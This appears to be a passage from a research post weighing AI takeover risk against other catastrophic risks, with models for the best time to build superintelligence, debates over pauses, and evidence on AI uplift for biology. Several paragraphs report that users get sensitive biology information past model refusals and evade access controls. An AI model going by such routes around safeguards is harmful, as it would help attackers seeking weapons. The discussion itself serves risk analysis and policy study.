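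War or a pandemic could also damage the institutions that would govern AI. This probably makes a failed transition more likely, though the evidence is indirect. The United States and Russia reportedly held up progress towards a strong treaty on autonomous weapons, and poppinfresh expects hostility to have a similar effect on the governance of other new technologies. But when countries don't cooperate, they may avoid all making the same mistake. The Covid-19 pandemic, for example, could have been worse if every country had copied American policy.

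Disasters can also lead to better institutions. Bostrom discussed the argument that a moderate catastrophe could work like a vaccine, by frightening people into preparing for a worse one. He didn't endorse it, and he noted that societies might overreact. Countries founded the League of Nations after the First World War, but the Second began twenty years later, so the League is weak support for expecting a catastrophe to leave the world better prepared for AI.

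The fear of war may be enough to start a race to build AI. Leaders who expect to fight are more willing to make large and risky investments in military technology. A race would make a failed transition more likely, because developers in a hurry have less time to check that their AI is safe. The Cold War provides fairly good evidence that fear of war drives investment in weapons in general. Most of the growth in nuclear arsenals, along with the missiles and submarines that carry the warheads, came after 1945, when the superpowers feared war with each other. Applying this to AI relies on analogy, and fear might also lead states to develop better defences. poppinfresh was so unsure of the overall effect of international tension that the numerical model leaves it out.

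The approach of advanced AI may also change the risk of other catastrophes. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that the risk of nuclear war will rise as very capable AI approaches. If so, assuming a constant background risk would understate the risk in the last years before the transition.

A war that humanity survives could still matter if it made the AI transition more likely to fail. As a rough calculation, if the 35% chance of a great-power conflict by 2100 is spread evenly over the years, there is about a 5% chance of one in the ten years before the transition. Suppose such a war would raise the chance of a failed transition from 20% to 30%. Preventing it would then add about half a percentage point to humanity's chance of survival, compared with 2.4 points for removing all background risk. If the transition comes in year 3 instead, the chance of a war before it is below 2%, and preventing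 that war adds less than 0.2 points. The 30% figure is invented, and a war might not make failure more likely at all.

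## When to take a dangerous step that would end other dangers

The running example fixes the AI transition at the end of year 10, but people may have some choice over the date. Similarly, a patient can put off dangerous surgery until surgeons have had more practice, but may die while waiting.

In Binder's simple model of this choice (2021), the best time for the transition is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard rate, as Bostrom explains in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

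### The best moment to stop waiting

Binder assumes that humanity can build a superintelligence whenever it tries. If the superintelligence is aligned, humanity achieves its full potential and nothing else can go wrong. If it isn't, humanity goes extinct. The only aim is to make the good outcome as likely as possible.

Let *h* be the background hazard rate, and let *q*(*t*) be the chance that the transition succeeds if people attempt it at time *t*.

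1. With a constant *h*, the chance of surviving until *t* is e^(−*ht*).
2. The overall chance of the good outcome is e^(−*ht*) × *q*(*t*).
3. Waiting changes that chance at a rate of e^(−*ht*) × (*q*′ − *hq*), where *q*′ is the yearly gain in the chance of success.
4. Waiting therefore helps while *q*′/*q* is greater than *h*, and it should stop when *q*′/*q* = *h*.

Suppose the dangerous step has an 80% chance of success and another year of safety research would raise that to 82%. That is a proportional gain of 2.5%, far more than a background risk of 0.3% a year, so people should wait.

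To find the actual date, Binder supposes that the chance of failure, *r*, falls exponentially at rate *k*. Since *q* = 1 − *r*, the yearly gain *q*′ is *kr*, and waiting should stop when *kr* = *h*(1 − *r*). Rearranging this gives the risk worth accepting:

*r* = *h* ÷ (*h* + *k*)

In Binder's example, *k* is 10% a year and *h* is 0.1% a year, so the acceptable risk is 0.001 ÷ 0.101, or about 1%. The starting level of danger affects how long humanity should wait, but not the risk it should accept when it takes the step.

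The running example has a higher background risk of 0.3% a year. With *k* at 10%, the acceptable risk is 0.003 ÷ 0.103, or about 2.9%. If the risk of failure is 20% in year 10, it takes another 19 years to fall to 2.9%.

| Years of waiting after year 10 | Chance of surviving until the transition | Chance that the transition fails | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0% | 20.0% | 77.6% |
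| 5 | 95.6% | 12.1% | 84.0% |
| 10 | 94.2% | 7.4% | 87.2% |
| 19 | 91.7% | 3.0% | 88.9% |
| 30 | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.8% |
| 50 | 83.5% | 0.1% | 83.4% |

Most of the gain comes in the first ten years, and waiting a decade too long reduces it by only about one percentage point, so missing the best date by a few years makes little difference.

The speed of safety progress, *k*, matters much more. If *k* is 50% a year, the best wait is only seven years, because the step's risk soon becomes tiny. At 5% a year, the best wait is 25 years. If *k* is below 1.2% a year, humanity should go ahead at once, because safety improves too slowly to make up for the background risk of waiting.

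The rule can also mislead if progress is uneven. If safety research stalled for five years before a breakthrough, *q*′/*q* would fall below *h* during the stall, even though waiting for the breakthrough might be better. But waiting forever is never best in this model. If background risk never falls below some fixed minimum above zero, it eventually kills everyone, so even a very dangerous transition is better than none.

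### How a choice of date changes priorities

When the date was fixed, work on AI risk was worth far more than work on background risk. If people can choose the best date, this ranking flips:

| What people achieve | Gain if the transition comes in year 10 | Gain if people choose the best date |
|---|---|---|
| Cut background risk by a tenth | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Cut the chance of a failed transition by a tenth | 1.9 points | 0.3 points |

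People who can wait remove most of the AI risk by waiting. Only about 3% is left when they go ahead, so cutting it by a tenth gains little. But waiting also exposes them to background risk for 29 years instead of ten. Work on pandemics or nuclear war makes those years safer, which gives AI researchers more time.

Faster safety research would also help, but raising *k* from 10% to 11% gains about 0.5 points, less than cutting background risk by a tenth would. The reversal depends on somebody being able to hold back the transition for about two decades, which may be impossible.

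### Why a threatened government would go sooner

Binder points out that most decision-makers care about their own survival, or that of their values, as well as humanity's. A government can lose a nuclear war that most of humanity survives, so it faces a higher hazard rate than humanity does, and the same formula implies that it should accept more risk.

Suppose a government thinks it has a 1% chance of destruction each year. With *k* at 10%, it would accept a transition risk of 0.01 ÷ 0.11, or about 9%, compared with 2.9% for humanity. In the running example, it would wait eight years rather than 19, and humanity's chance of survival would be nearly three percentage points lower than it could have been.

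This is why Binder worries that sharing safety techniques could backfire. If a new technique cuts the risk from 12% to 8%, the government goes ahead, although humanity would do better to wait. Drivers may behave similarly. *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum essay, cites Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

But the technique does harm only if the government would otherwise have waited for a much safer transition. Without the technique, the risk would have fallen from 12% to 9% in under three years, and the government would have gone ahead then. Going ahead now at 8% is slightly better for everyone. Secrecy helps if it allows time for something else, such as a treaty under which everybody waits until the risk is 2.9%. With these numbers, keeping the technique secret is better only if it gives at least a 64% chance of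 such a treaty. Secrecy is unlikely to give that high a chance, so the case for sharing safety techniques usually holds despite this objection.

### A simpler rule with guessed numbers

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compared how much another year of alignment research reduces AI risk with how much the other risks grow in that year. If AI risk falls by more than the other risks grow, humanity should wait.

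McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This is between Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for the century, which assumes serious work on safety, and the 90% or more that McAleese thought possible if nobody had worked on alignment. McAleese also guessed that the risk would fall by one percentage point a year, so solving alignment would take about fifty years.

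For the other risks, McAleese used Ord's estimates. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Natural pandemics are less likely to cause one, as are all other natural risks combined. These state risks add up to about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the yearly fall in AI risk. McAleese concluded that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence by a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

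Only other dangerous new technologies could therefore justify rushing to build superintelligence. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other risks from human activity, including unforeseen ones, add up to about an 8% chance of existential catastrophe this century, close to his 10% for AI. An early superintelligence might help humanity survive these other risks.

McAleese's numbers make even this a weak reason to hurry. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is about 0.08% a year, only a twelfth of the yearly fall in AI risk. Hurrying would make sense if the danger were concentrated in the few years before AI, or if alignment research had almost stopped making progress. McAleese also suggested slowing the other dangerous technologies, which would give alignment researchers more time without adding to the other risks.

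The most doubtful guess is that AI risk falls steadily by one point a year. Getting from 2% to 1% is probably much harder than getting from 50% to 49%. McAleese expected that a growing number of researchers, and methods more relevant to the final AI, would make up for this. If they don't, the result is still a long wait. Suppose AI risk starts at 50% and falls each year by 2% of its remaining level, which is still one point in the first year. Binder's formula then gives an acceptable risk of about 4% and a wait of more than a century.

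All this depends on background risk being as low as Ord thinks. The running example uses a background risk of 0.3% a year, more than three times the total that McAleese took from Ord, so the case for going ahead early is stronger there.

### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom reaches a very different answer by considering only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, so waiting is much more dangerous for them than for humanity as a species.

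Bostrom first compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

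This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If successful AI gave people only 20 extra years, so that they had 60 left instead of 40, the threshold would drop to 33%.

The 97% is also a threshold for now or never. It doesn't mean that people should accept such a risk if they could reduce it by waiting, so Bostrom next lets them choose a date. The calculation closely resembles Binder's. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly chance of death today and *m*₁ the chance after a successful transition. If the transition risk falls at rate *k*, the risk worth accepting is

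(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *k*)

Since *m*₁ is tiny, this is almost Binder's formula with an individual's death rate in place of humanity's hazard rate. The death rate *m*₀ is 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, which is about eight times the background risk in the running example. If the transition risk falls by 10% a year, the acceptable risk is about 19%.

If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is therefore eight months in Bostrom's model and 19 years in Binder's. The results can differ even with the same assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how quickly it is getting safer, because the models differ in whose survival counts. In the running example, waiting eight months gives humanity a 79% chance of survival, ten percentage points less than waiting 19 years.

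Bostrom also tries other assumptions about what people value. This table keeps the yearly fall in risk at 10%:

| What people value | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all counted equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| The same, but with the future discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounting, with life after the transition twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
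| As in the row above, but each extra year matters less in a longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Most of the waits are short, but if the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 1% a year, the 3% discount rate lengthens the best wait from 14 years to 76.

### Pausing just before deployment

Safety may improve faster at some stages than at others. Until a superintelligence exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that point, then diminishing returns as researchers run out of easy problems.

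In one version of the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% or less after that. If the risk is 20% when the system is ready, the best pause is 1.3 years, the combined length of the first two stages. If the risk is 5%, the best pause is under four months.

Bostrom's advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to develop the capability quickly and then be ready to pause before deploying it fully. In one scenario, the system would normally take five years to build, but people who could speed this up would build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

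This only works if the fast stage of safety research happens. Developers who rush to build the system and then find it no easier to make safe will have given up years of preparation for nothing. Developers must also be willing to stop when it is hardest to do so, after they have finished a very valuable product.

Tests can help developers decide when to launch. Bostrom models developers who don't know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, and who learn about it from occasional, imperfect tests. Their best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one case, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Both are improvements by the model's standard, but Bostrom warns that tests are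 valuable only if developers act on the results.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Olle Häggström, who credits Bostrom as a major influence, criticized the paper in *Full speed ahead!* (Häggström, 2026). He first objects that it leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom had spent years defending. Bostrom says openly that the paper takes only the perspective of existing people and leaves the other for later work. Häggström thinks this is inadequate, because policymakers may use the conclusions now and the later work may never appear.

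This objection is decisive if the aim is to reduce existential risk, which matters largely because of the future it would destroy. Bostrom himself notes that his 2003 work on delayed technology showed very long delays can be best if future people count. But Binder's model also has a gap, because it leaves out the people who would die during the wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, more than a billion people would die in 19 years, and an aligned superintelligence might have saved many of them. Someone who cares about both present and future people would probably choose a date between the two answers.

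Häggström also doubts that the model describes what living people want, since most would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom partly anticipates this objection. He accepts that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so one version of the model gives less weight to extra years in a long life. Even in that version, the wait is only about a year when the risk starts at 20%.

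People also care about each other, but Bostrom argues that the effects of this roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want to delay the step for their grandchildren's sake while the young may want to hurry it for their grandparents' sake. His argument covers only people who are already alive, and Häggström cares about those who aren't yet born.

The last objection is about consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing this. Calculating average life expectancy can't answer this objection. It is more pressing because Bostrom finds that the old, ill and poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. But he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go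 wrong.

### Whether wealth can justify the risk

AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk this could justify. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but also brings a 1% chance of extinction. People can switch the AI off whenever they like.

Americans today value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore as bad for them as losing 6% of their consumption. Using the AI would raise their consumption by 10%, so they should use it. As they get richer, they value life more highly compared with extra consumption. They should stop using the AI when they value a year of life at ten times what they consume in a year.

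How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people. If each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, they should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If wellbeing instead has an upper limit, as a standard alternative assumes, they should stop after four and a half years, with a risk of 4%. If the extinction risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should never switch the AI on in either case.

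Jones found that if AI also reduces death rates, people may accept large risks even when they care little about extra wealth, because they are then weighing lives against lives. Reducing background risk would have the same effect. The strongest reason to take a dangerous step early is therefore that it would save lives, either by curing disease or by preventing other catastrophes.

In Jones's simple model, the economy grows only while the AI is running. Houlden (2024), in a forum post on *The AI Dilemma*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year without AI, which weakens the case for taking the risk. In one example, this change shortens the optimal period of AI use from 37 years to 15.

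Houlden also considers a six-month pause that cuts the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if people keep valuing extra wealth and either care a lot about the future or the risk falls to 0.9%. When Houlden let the planner choose the length of the pause, the best choice was often no pause and sometimes one as long as 13 years. He later reported an error in the code for that calculation, and the corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed. His model doesn't include other catastrophes that AI could prevent.

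### Whether waiting makes AI safer

A delay helps only if people use it to do safety research and developers apply the results. Binder and McAleese instead assume that risk falls as time passes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up.

Two months later, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished training some models and would have moved on to the next stage anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement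 as cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it.

Researchers also disagree about how much safety a delay can add. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz accepts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence. If alignment needs a new idea rather than more careful work, a delay of a few months may achieve nothing, but a delay of several years might help.

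Waiting could even make the transition more dangerous. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance suddenly when the pause ends. McAleese adds that cheaper hardware would let more groups build a superintelligence, including groups that can't afford a safety team. If waiting does add danger, *k* in the formula is negative, and people should go ahead at once unless they can also stop hardware progress.

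### Whether anyone can enforce a pause

The models have a single decision-maker, but several companies and countries are building advanced AI. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter warning that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They said the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development didn't yet exist, and asked the US government to support international work on them.

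A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave the example of a careful company with an 80% chance of making the transition go well, whose rivals have only a 60% chance. If the careful company stops alone, it makes things worse. This reasoning is valid, but a company that wrongly thinks it is the most careful can use it too.

Bostrom discusses three kinds of pause. A company with a lead can use some of that lead to work on safety. This needs no new laws and ends when a rival catches up. A government can ban development in its own country for longer, but the work may then move abroad or into the military. An international agreement could last longest, but countries might cheat, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Enforcing the agreement could also require dangerous amounts of surveillance and control.

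Leads in AI development are short at present. Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first, but he wants laws to slow development down.

The AI Futures Project wants to go much further. It proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* reported. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argued in *How to pace the US frontier* that starting with American regulation may be better. Slower American progress would slow China too, they wrote, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal.

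After Anthropic's announcement, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated what different measures would achieve. All the figures are medians with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic delays pretraining by six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
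| All companies wait 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same milestones |

The pretraining delay has a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model's estimate of this effect is slightly too low. The figures for the waiting periods are based on companies keeping the waits in place throughout the period of rapid AI progress, but Anthropic has adopted its 14-day wait only as an experiment.

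In the running example, delaying a year beyond year 10 initially raises the chance of survival by about 1.7 percentage points. Two or three days therefore add about 0.01 points, and five months about 0.7. The six weeks may do more good than this if they make Anthropic's next model better aligned or harder to steal, since these estimates only count the effect of timing. The waiting periods are closer to the pause Bostrom recommends, because they come after developers have a finished model to study, but 14 days is far shorter than the months or years in his results.

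Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing the race. Until there is an agreement, delays are likely to last days or months, so the priorities in the running example stay close to those for a fixed date, which favour work on AI risk.

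### When background risk changes

The formula uses the background hazard rate at the time of the decision, and that rate may change. In the running example, the best wait is 19 years with a rate of 0.3%. It falls to eight years if the rate rises to 1% as AI approaches, and grows to 30 years if the rate drops to 0.1%.

Bostrom thinks that death rates are more likely to rise than fall suddenly around the arrival of very capable AI, since weaker systems might already increase other dangers, while new medicines would need years of trials. In one of his cases, with an initial AI risk of 20%, doubling the death rate shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to under seven months. If a medical breakthrough instead lowered death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds before the transition, the best pause with an initial AI risk of 50% would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3.

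How countries pause may change the background risk, so two pauses of the same length could carry very different risks. If both sides can verify a slowdown, each would be less likely to attack out of fear of the other's AI. Poor verification could make an attack more likely, because each side might accuse the other of cheating.

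## How far aligned AI would lower the other risks

In the running example so far, a successful AI transition has either ended background risk or left it unchanged. The real effect is probably somewhere in between. It may also change over time, because AI that speeds up research could make some risks worse years before any AI can protect people from them.

### Why biological risk may rise first

People who want superintelligence soon sometimes argue that without it, humanity will die of something else, most likely an engineered disease. Dickens (2026) replies in *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* that AI will raise the risk of such a disease before it can prevent one.

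AI models can be trained to refuse to help with weapons, but Dickens expects attackers to get around the refusals, since they need to find only one gap and a developer has to close them all. Even if the leading company manages that, a competitor probably won't. He also thinks biological risk would rise even if every model refused, because AI speeds up biology in general. In his view, nobody in 2026 can make a disease that kills everyone, because humanity doesn't know enough. He expects humanity to learn enough within about a hundred years without AI. If AI fits that research into ten years, somebody will be able to make the disease by 2036, even if no AI ever worked on it.

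Dickens claims that AI raises the yearly risk from that research, because discoveries come faster and governments have less time to respond to each one. He leaves open whether AI raises the total risk, since AI scientists might be safer than human ones for the same amount of work.

Dickens accepts that a superintelligence could eventually remove the danger of engineered diseases, but only by making it impossible for anyone to turn advanced biology into a weapon. He can't see how it would do that unless AI did all the science. A government could control the AI while the AI controlled everybody else, but Dickens thinks this would start to resemble totalitarianism even if voters chose the government. If he is right, people can't have both full protection from these diseases and control over their own future.

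The dangerous period starts when AI begins to speed up biology and ends when AI can stop anyone from misusing it. A shorter period means less biological risk but gives people less time to align the AI. Dickens therefore expects the biological risk from AI to be lowest in the futures where AI is most dangerous. That would make the two risks negatively correlated, whereas the running example treats them as independent.

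### Whether defence would keep up

Dickens considers the balance between attack and defence irrelevant here, because the ability to cause extinction rises from roughly zero to something above zero whichever side has the advantage. This is true, but the balance helps determine how much risk that ability adds. An extra 0.001% a year would hardly matter, while an extra 1% would more than quadruple background risk in the running example.

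A commenter on Dickens's essay objected that he assumes AI will speed up biological research but not the work of managing it. The commenter gave the example of computer security, where a model that can find software flaws can also help fix them. If the developer releases the model to defenders first, they can patch the flaws it finds before attackers have an equally capable model.

Defence may be harder in biology than in computer security. People can install a software patch in minutes, but they have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade the public to take it. Another comment in the same discussion argued that defence should win in most of computer security, but that nobody knows whether it would in biology, where attackers could target crops or wild ecosystems as well as people. It also suggested that the United States is less ready for a pandemic now than before Covid-19, because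 health authorities have lost trust and money.

One commenter, who agreed with most of Dickens's analysis, objected that people can choose what AI speeds up. Developers could collect data and train models for defensive work, and governments could use AI to watch for new hazards and for purchases of dangerous materials. The commenter didn't expect these measures to work forever but thought they could provide a lot more time. Surveillance has its own dangers, so the commenter preferred narrow tools that monitor biological threats and can't do much else.

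Someone also compared AI with the internet, guessing that the internet had at least quadrupled the risk of malicious biological research by spreading information and connecting people who shared violent interests. Few people would conclude that governments should have shut the internet down in 1995. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks biological risk alone justifies stopping AI, but Dickens concludes only that protection from engineered diseases is a bad reason to speed AI up.

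### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

AI already helps beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Those who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed, although the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than beginners using them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

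The results in a real laboratory were much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus. Half had AI models as well as the internet. Of these, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

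So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a huge benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one that would still matter.

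Those models are now out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' conversations with the models and identifies serious model errors that 2026 models no longer make. Participants may have failed because of bad advice as well as poor laboratory technique, so a trial with current models could find a larger effect. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns biosecurity professionals against relying on laboratory inexperience as a safeguard.

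Machines may eventually do some of the practical work too. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a system in Shanghai that turns ordinary requests into molecular biology experiments and runs the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some of the breakdowns, and the demonstrations didn't involve cells or animals. These demonstrations show AI speeding up biology in general, as Dickens expects, but they don't show that a beginner could use such a laboratory to do harm.

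*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December and August in which people may have been using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Anthropic saw the cases as evidence that researchers linked to hostile states do serious work with both peaceful and military uses, and routinely get around its access controls, though it didn't conclude that attacks were imminent. In a survey the paper cites, 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought AI meaningfully raises the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years.

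None of this gives a probability of extinction. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between test scores and an estimate of real danger. Part of that gap is that tests can't measure how many people want to kill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* offers some reassurance about that number. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine a year, so ability has spread widely, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare, and the deadliest in modern American history killed five people. But this record covers only people who could get a doctorate, and one successful attack with an extinction-level disease would be enough.

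Governments sound more certain about cyberattacks. In June 2026, officials from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was about to greatly strengthen hackers (Reuters, *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*, 2026). In December, Britain's cybersecurity agency announced a "major step change" in AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks (NCSC, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). Both warnings are about attackers, but defenders have the same tools, and AI Governance Tracker's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists the overall balance between attack and defence as uncertain. A cyberattack is unlikely to end humanity's future directly. It would matter here mainly if it helped to start a war or let someone steal a dangerous AI model.

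### If background risk triples before the transition

The evidence points to a higher biological risk in the years before the transition, but it doesn't show how much higher. Suppose AI triples all background risk, from 0.3% to 0.9% a year, until the transition in year 10. This table assumes that a successful transition then ends background risk completely:

| Background risk before the transition | Gain from removing all background risk | Gain from removing all AI risk |
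|---|---|---|
| 0.3% a year | 2.4 points | 19.4 points |
| 0.9% a year | 6.9 points | 18.3 points |
| 2.2% a year | 16.0 points | 16.0 points |
| 3.0% a year | 21.0 points | 14.7 points |

Tripling the hazard makes background work almost three times as valuable, the same effect as moving the transition from year 10 to year 30. Removing AI risk is still worth more than twice as much as background work. Background work becomes more valuable only if the hazard exceeds about 2.2% a year, roughly seven times the original figure.

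On a literal reading of Dickens's scenario, background risk would be high enough for work on it to come first. If background risk depended only on how much research people had done, doing a hundred years of research in ten would bring a hundred years of risk in that decade, which is 26% in the running example, or about 3% a year. That is too pessimistic for background risk as a whole, since faster research doesn't make asteroid impacts more likely. But it shows that background work can come first even if aligned AI eventually removes every other danger.

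The tripled hazard also undermines the case for hurrying. If a faster AI programme brought the transition forward from year 10 to year 5 but tripled the hazard until then, the chance of a background catastrophe before the transition would rise from 3.0% to 4.4%.

### The chain of claims behind a safe future

The years after the transition matter even more, because there are ninety of them. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examined a strong version of the hope for these years. It is a version of the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through. Bernard divides the case for putting existential risk far above all other problems into four claims:

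1. Existential risk is high now, and people can reduce it.
2. Aligned AI will bring it down to a very low level and keep it there.
3. Reducing the risk will lead to a very long, large and good future.
4. Morality makes securing that future overwhelmingly important.

He then breaks these down into 18 premises. One is that the other risks are significant but don't kill everyone before aligned AI arrives. Five more concern what happens afterwards:

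- Aligned AI is capable enough to solve the other existential risks.
- It also stops any misaligned AI that somebody builds later.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- No bad actor ever controls an AI that simply follows its developers' intentions.
- No unknown danger appears that people and their AI can't deal with in time.

Bernard sees two ways aligned AI might lower the risk from engineered diseases. Technology might turn out to favour defence, though existing evidence can't settle this, or AI might stop people from using the weapons. Stopping them could require more surveillance than the public would accept. He also thinks AI might predict supervolcanoes or reduce their effects without being able to prevent them, and that wars between great powers could be harder still to address. Developers might also have to limit an AI's abilities to keep it aligned, which would leave it less able to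 deal with other dangers.

The premises about staying aligned are demanding because they require alignment to last indefinitely. People could corrupt an AI, or AI goals could drift away from humanity's over many generations of systems. Aligning AI once would therefore not be enough. People would have to keep AI aligned, or build an AI that could prevent every later failure.

Bernard concludes that a low credence in the whole chain is reasonable. For example, if all 18 premises are necessary and independent, and each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.00038%. At 75% each, it is 0.56%. He warns readers not to take these numbers seriously. The premises are probably correlated, since an AI that could solve one risk is more likely to be able to solve another, and some may not be necessary. Dividing a claim into many steps can also make it look less likely than it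 is, because people tend to give each step too low a probability and overlook other routes to the same result.

Most of the 18 premises also don't bear on residual risk. They include claims about animal welfare, digital minds and how to add up the value of lives, which matter for how good the future would be but not for whether a pandemic ends it. If we count only the five premises about the years after the transition and give each a 75% probability, the chance that all five are true is 24%. At 90% each, it is 59%.

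Bernard tests whether risk would fall almost to zero and stay there, which is a stronger claim than people need for setting priorities. Whether this happens affects how much the whole future is worth, as David Thorstad's model of existential risk also shows. But somebody choosing between pandemics and AI only needs to know how much risk would remain over the period they are planning for. An AI that halved the risk for ninety years would still change their priorities, even though risk would not have fallen almost to zero.

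### Obedient AI and protective AI

An AI aligned with humanity would prevent catastrophes even if its users wanted to cause them, while an AI aligned only with its users would be obedient. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build the obedient kind. Customers will pay for an AI that writes good software, but few will pay extra for one that protects other people from a war.

Obedient AI could still lower other risks if people used it to do so. Health agencies could develop vaccines faster, and governments could verify treaties more cheaply. But an attacker's AI would be just as obedient. Training AI to refuse harmful requests helps against some attackers, but it makes the AI less than fully obedient, and anyone who can modify the model may be able to remove the refusals.

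The claim that aligned AI would remove most other risks holds only if the AI is the protective kind or something else has the same effect. Obedient AI might be enough if defence had a lasting advantage, or if people who wanted to prevent catastrophes kept control of the most powerful systems. In the second case, humanity would depend on those people's intentions, the danger Dickens and Bernard both point to.

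If a successful AI transition only means that AI doesn't take over or kill everyone, success is easier to achieve but may leave a lot of risk from other sources. If it means that AI also protects humanity from everything else, the remaining risk is low by definition, but success is less likely. Combining the high chance of success from the first definition with the low remaining risk from the second would greatly overstate how much AI helps.

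### What intelligence can't solve quickly

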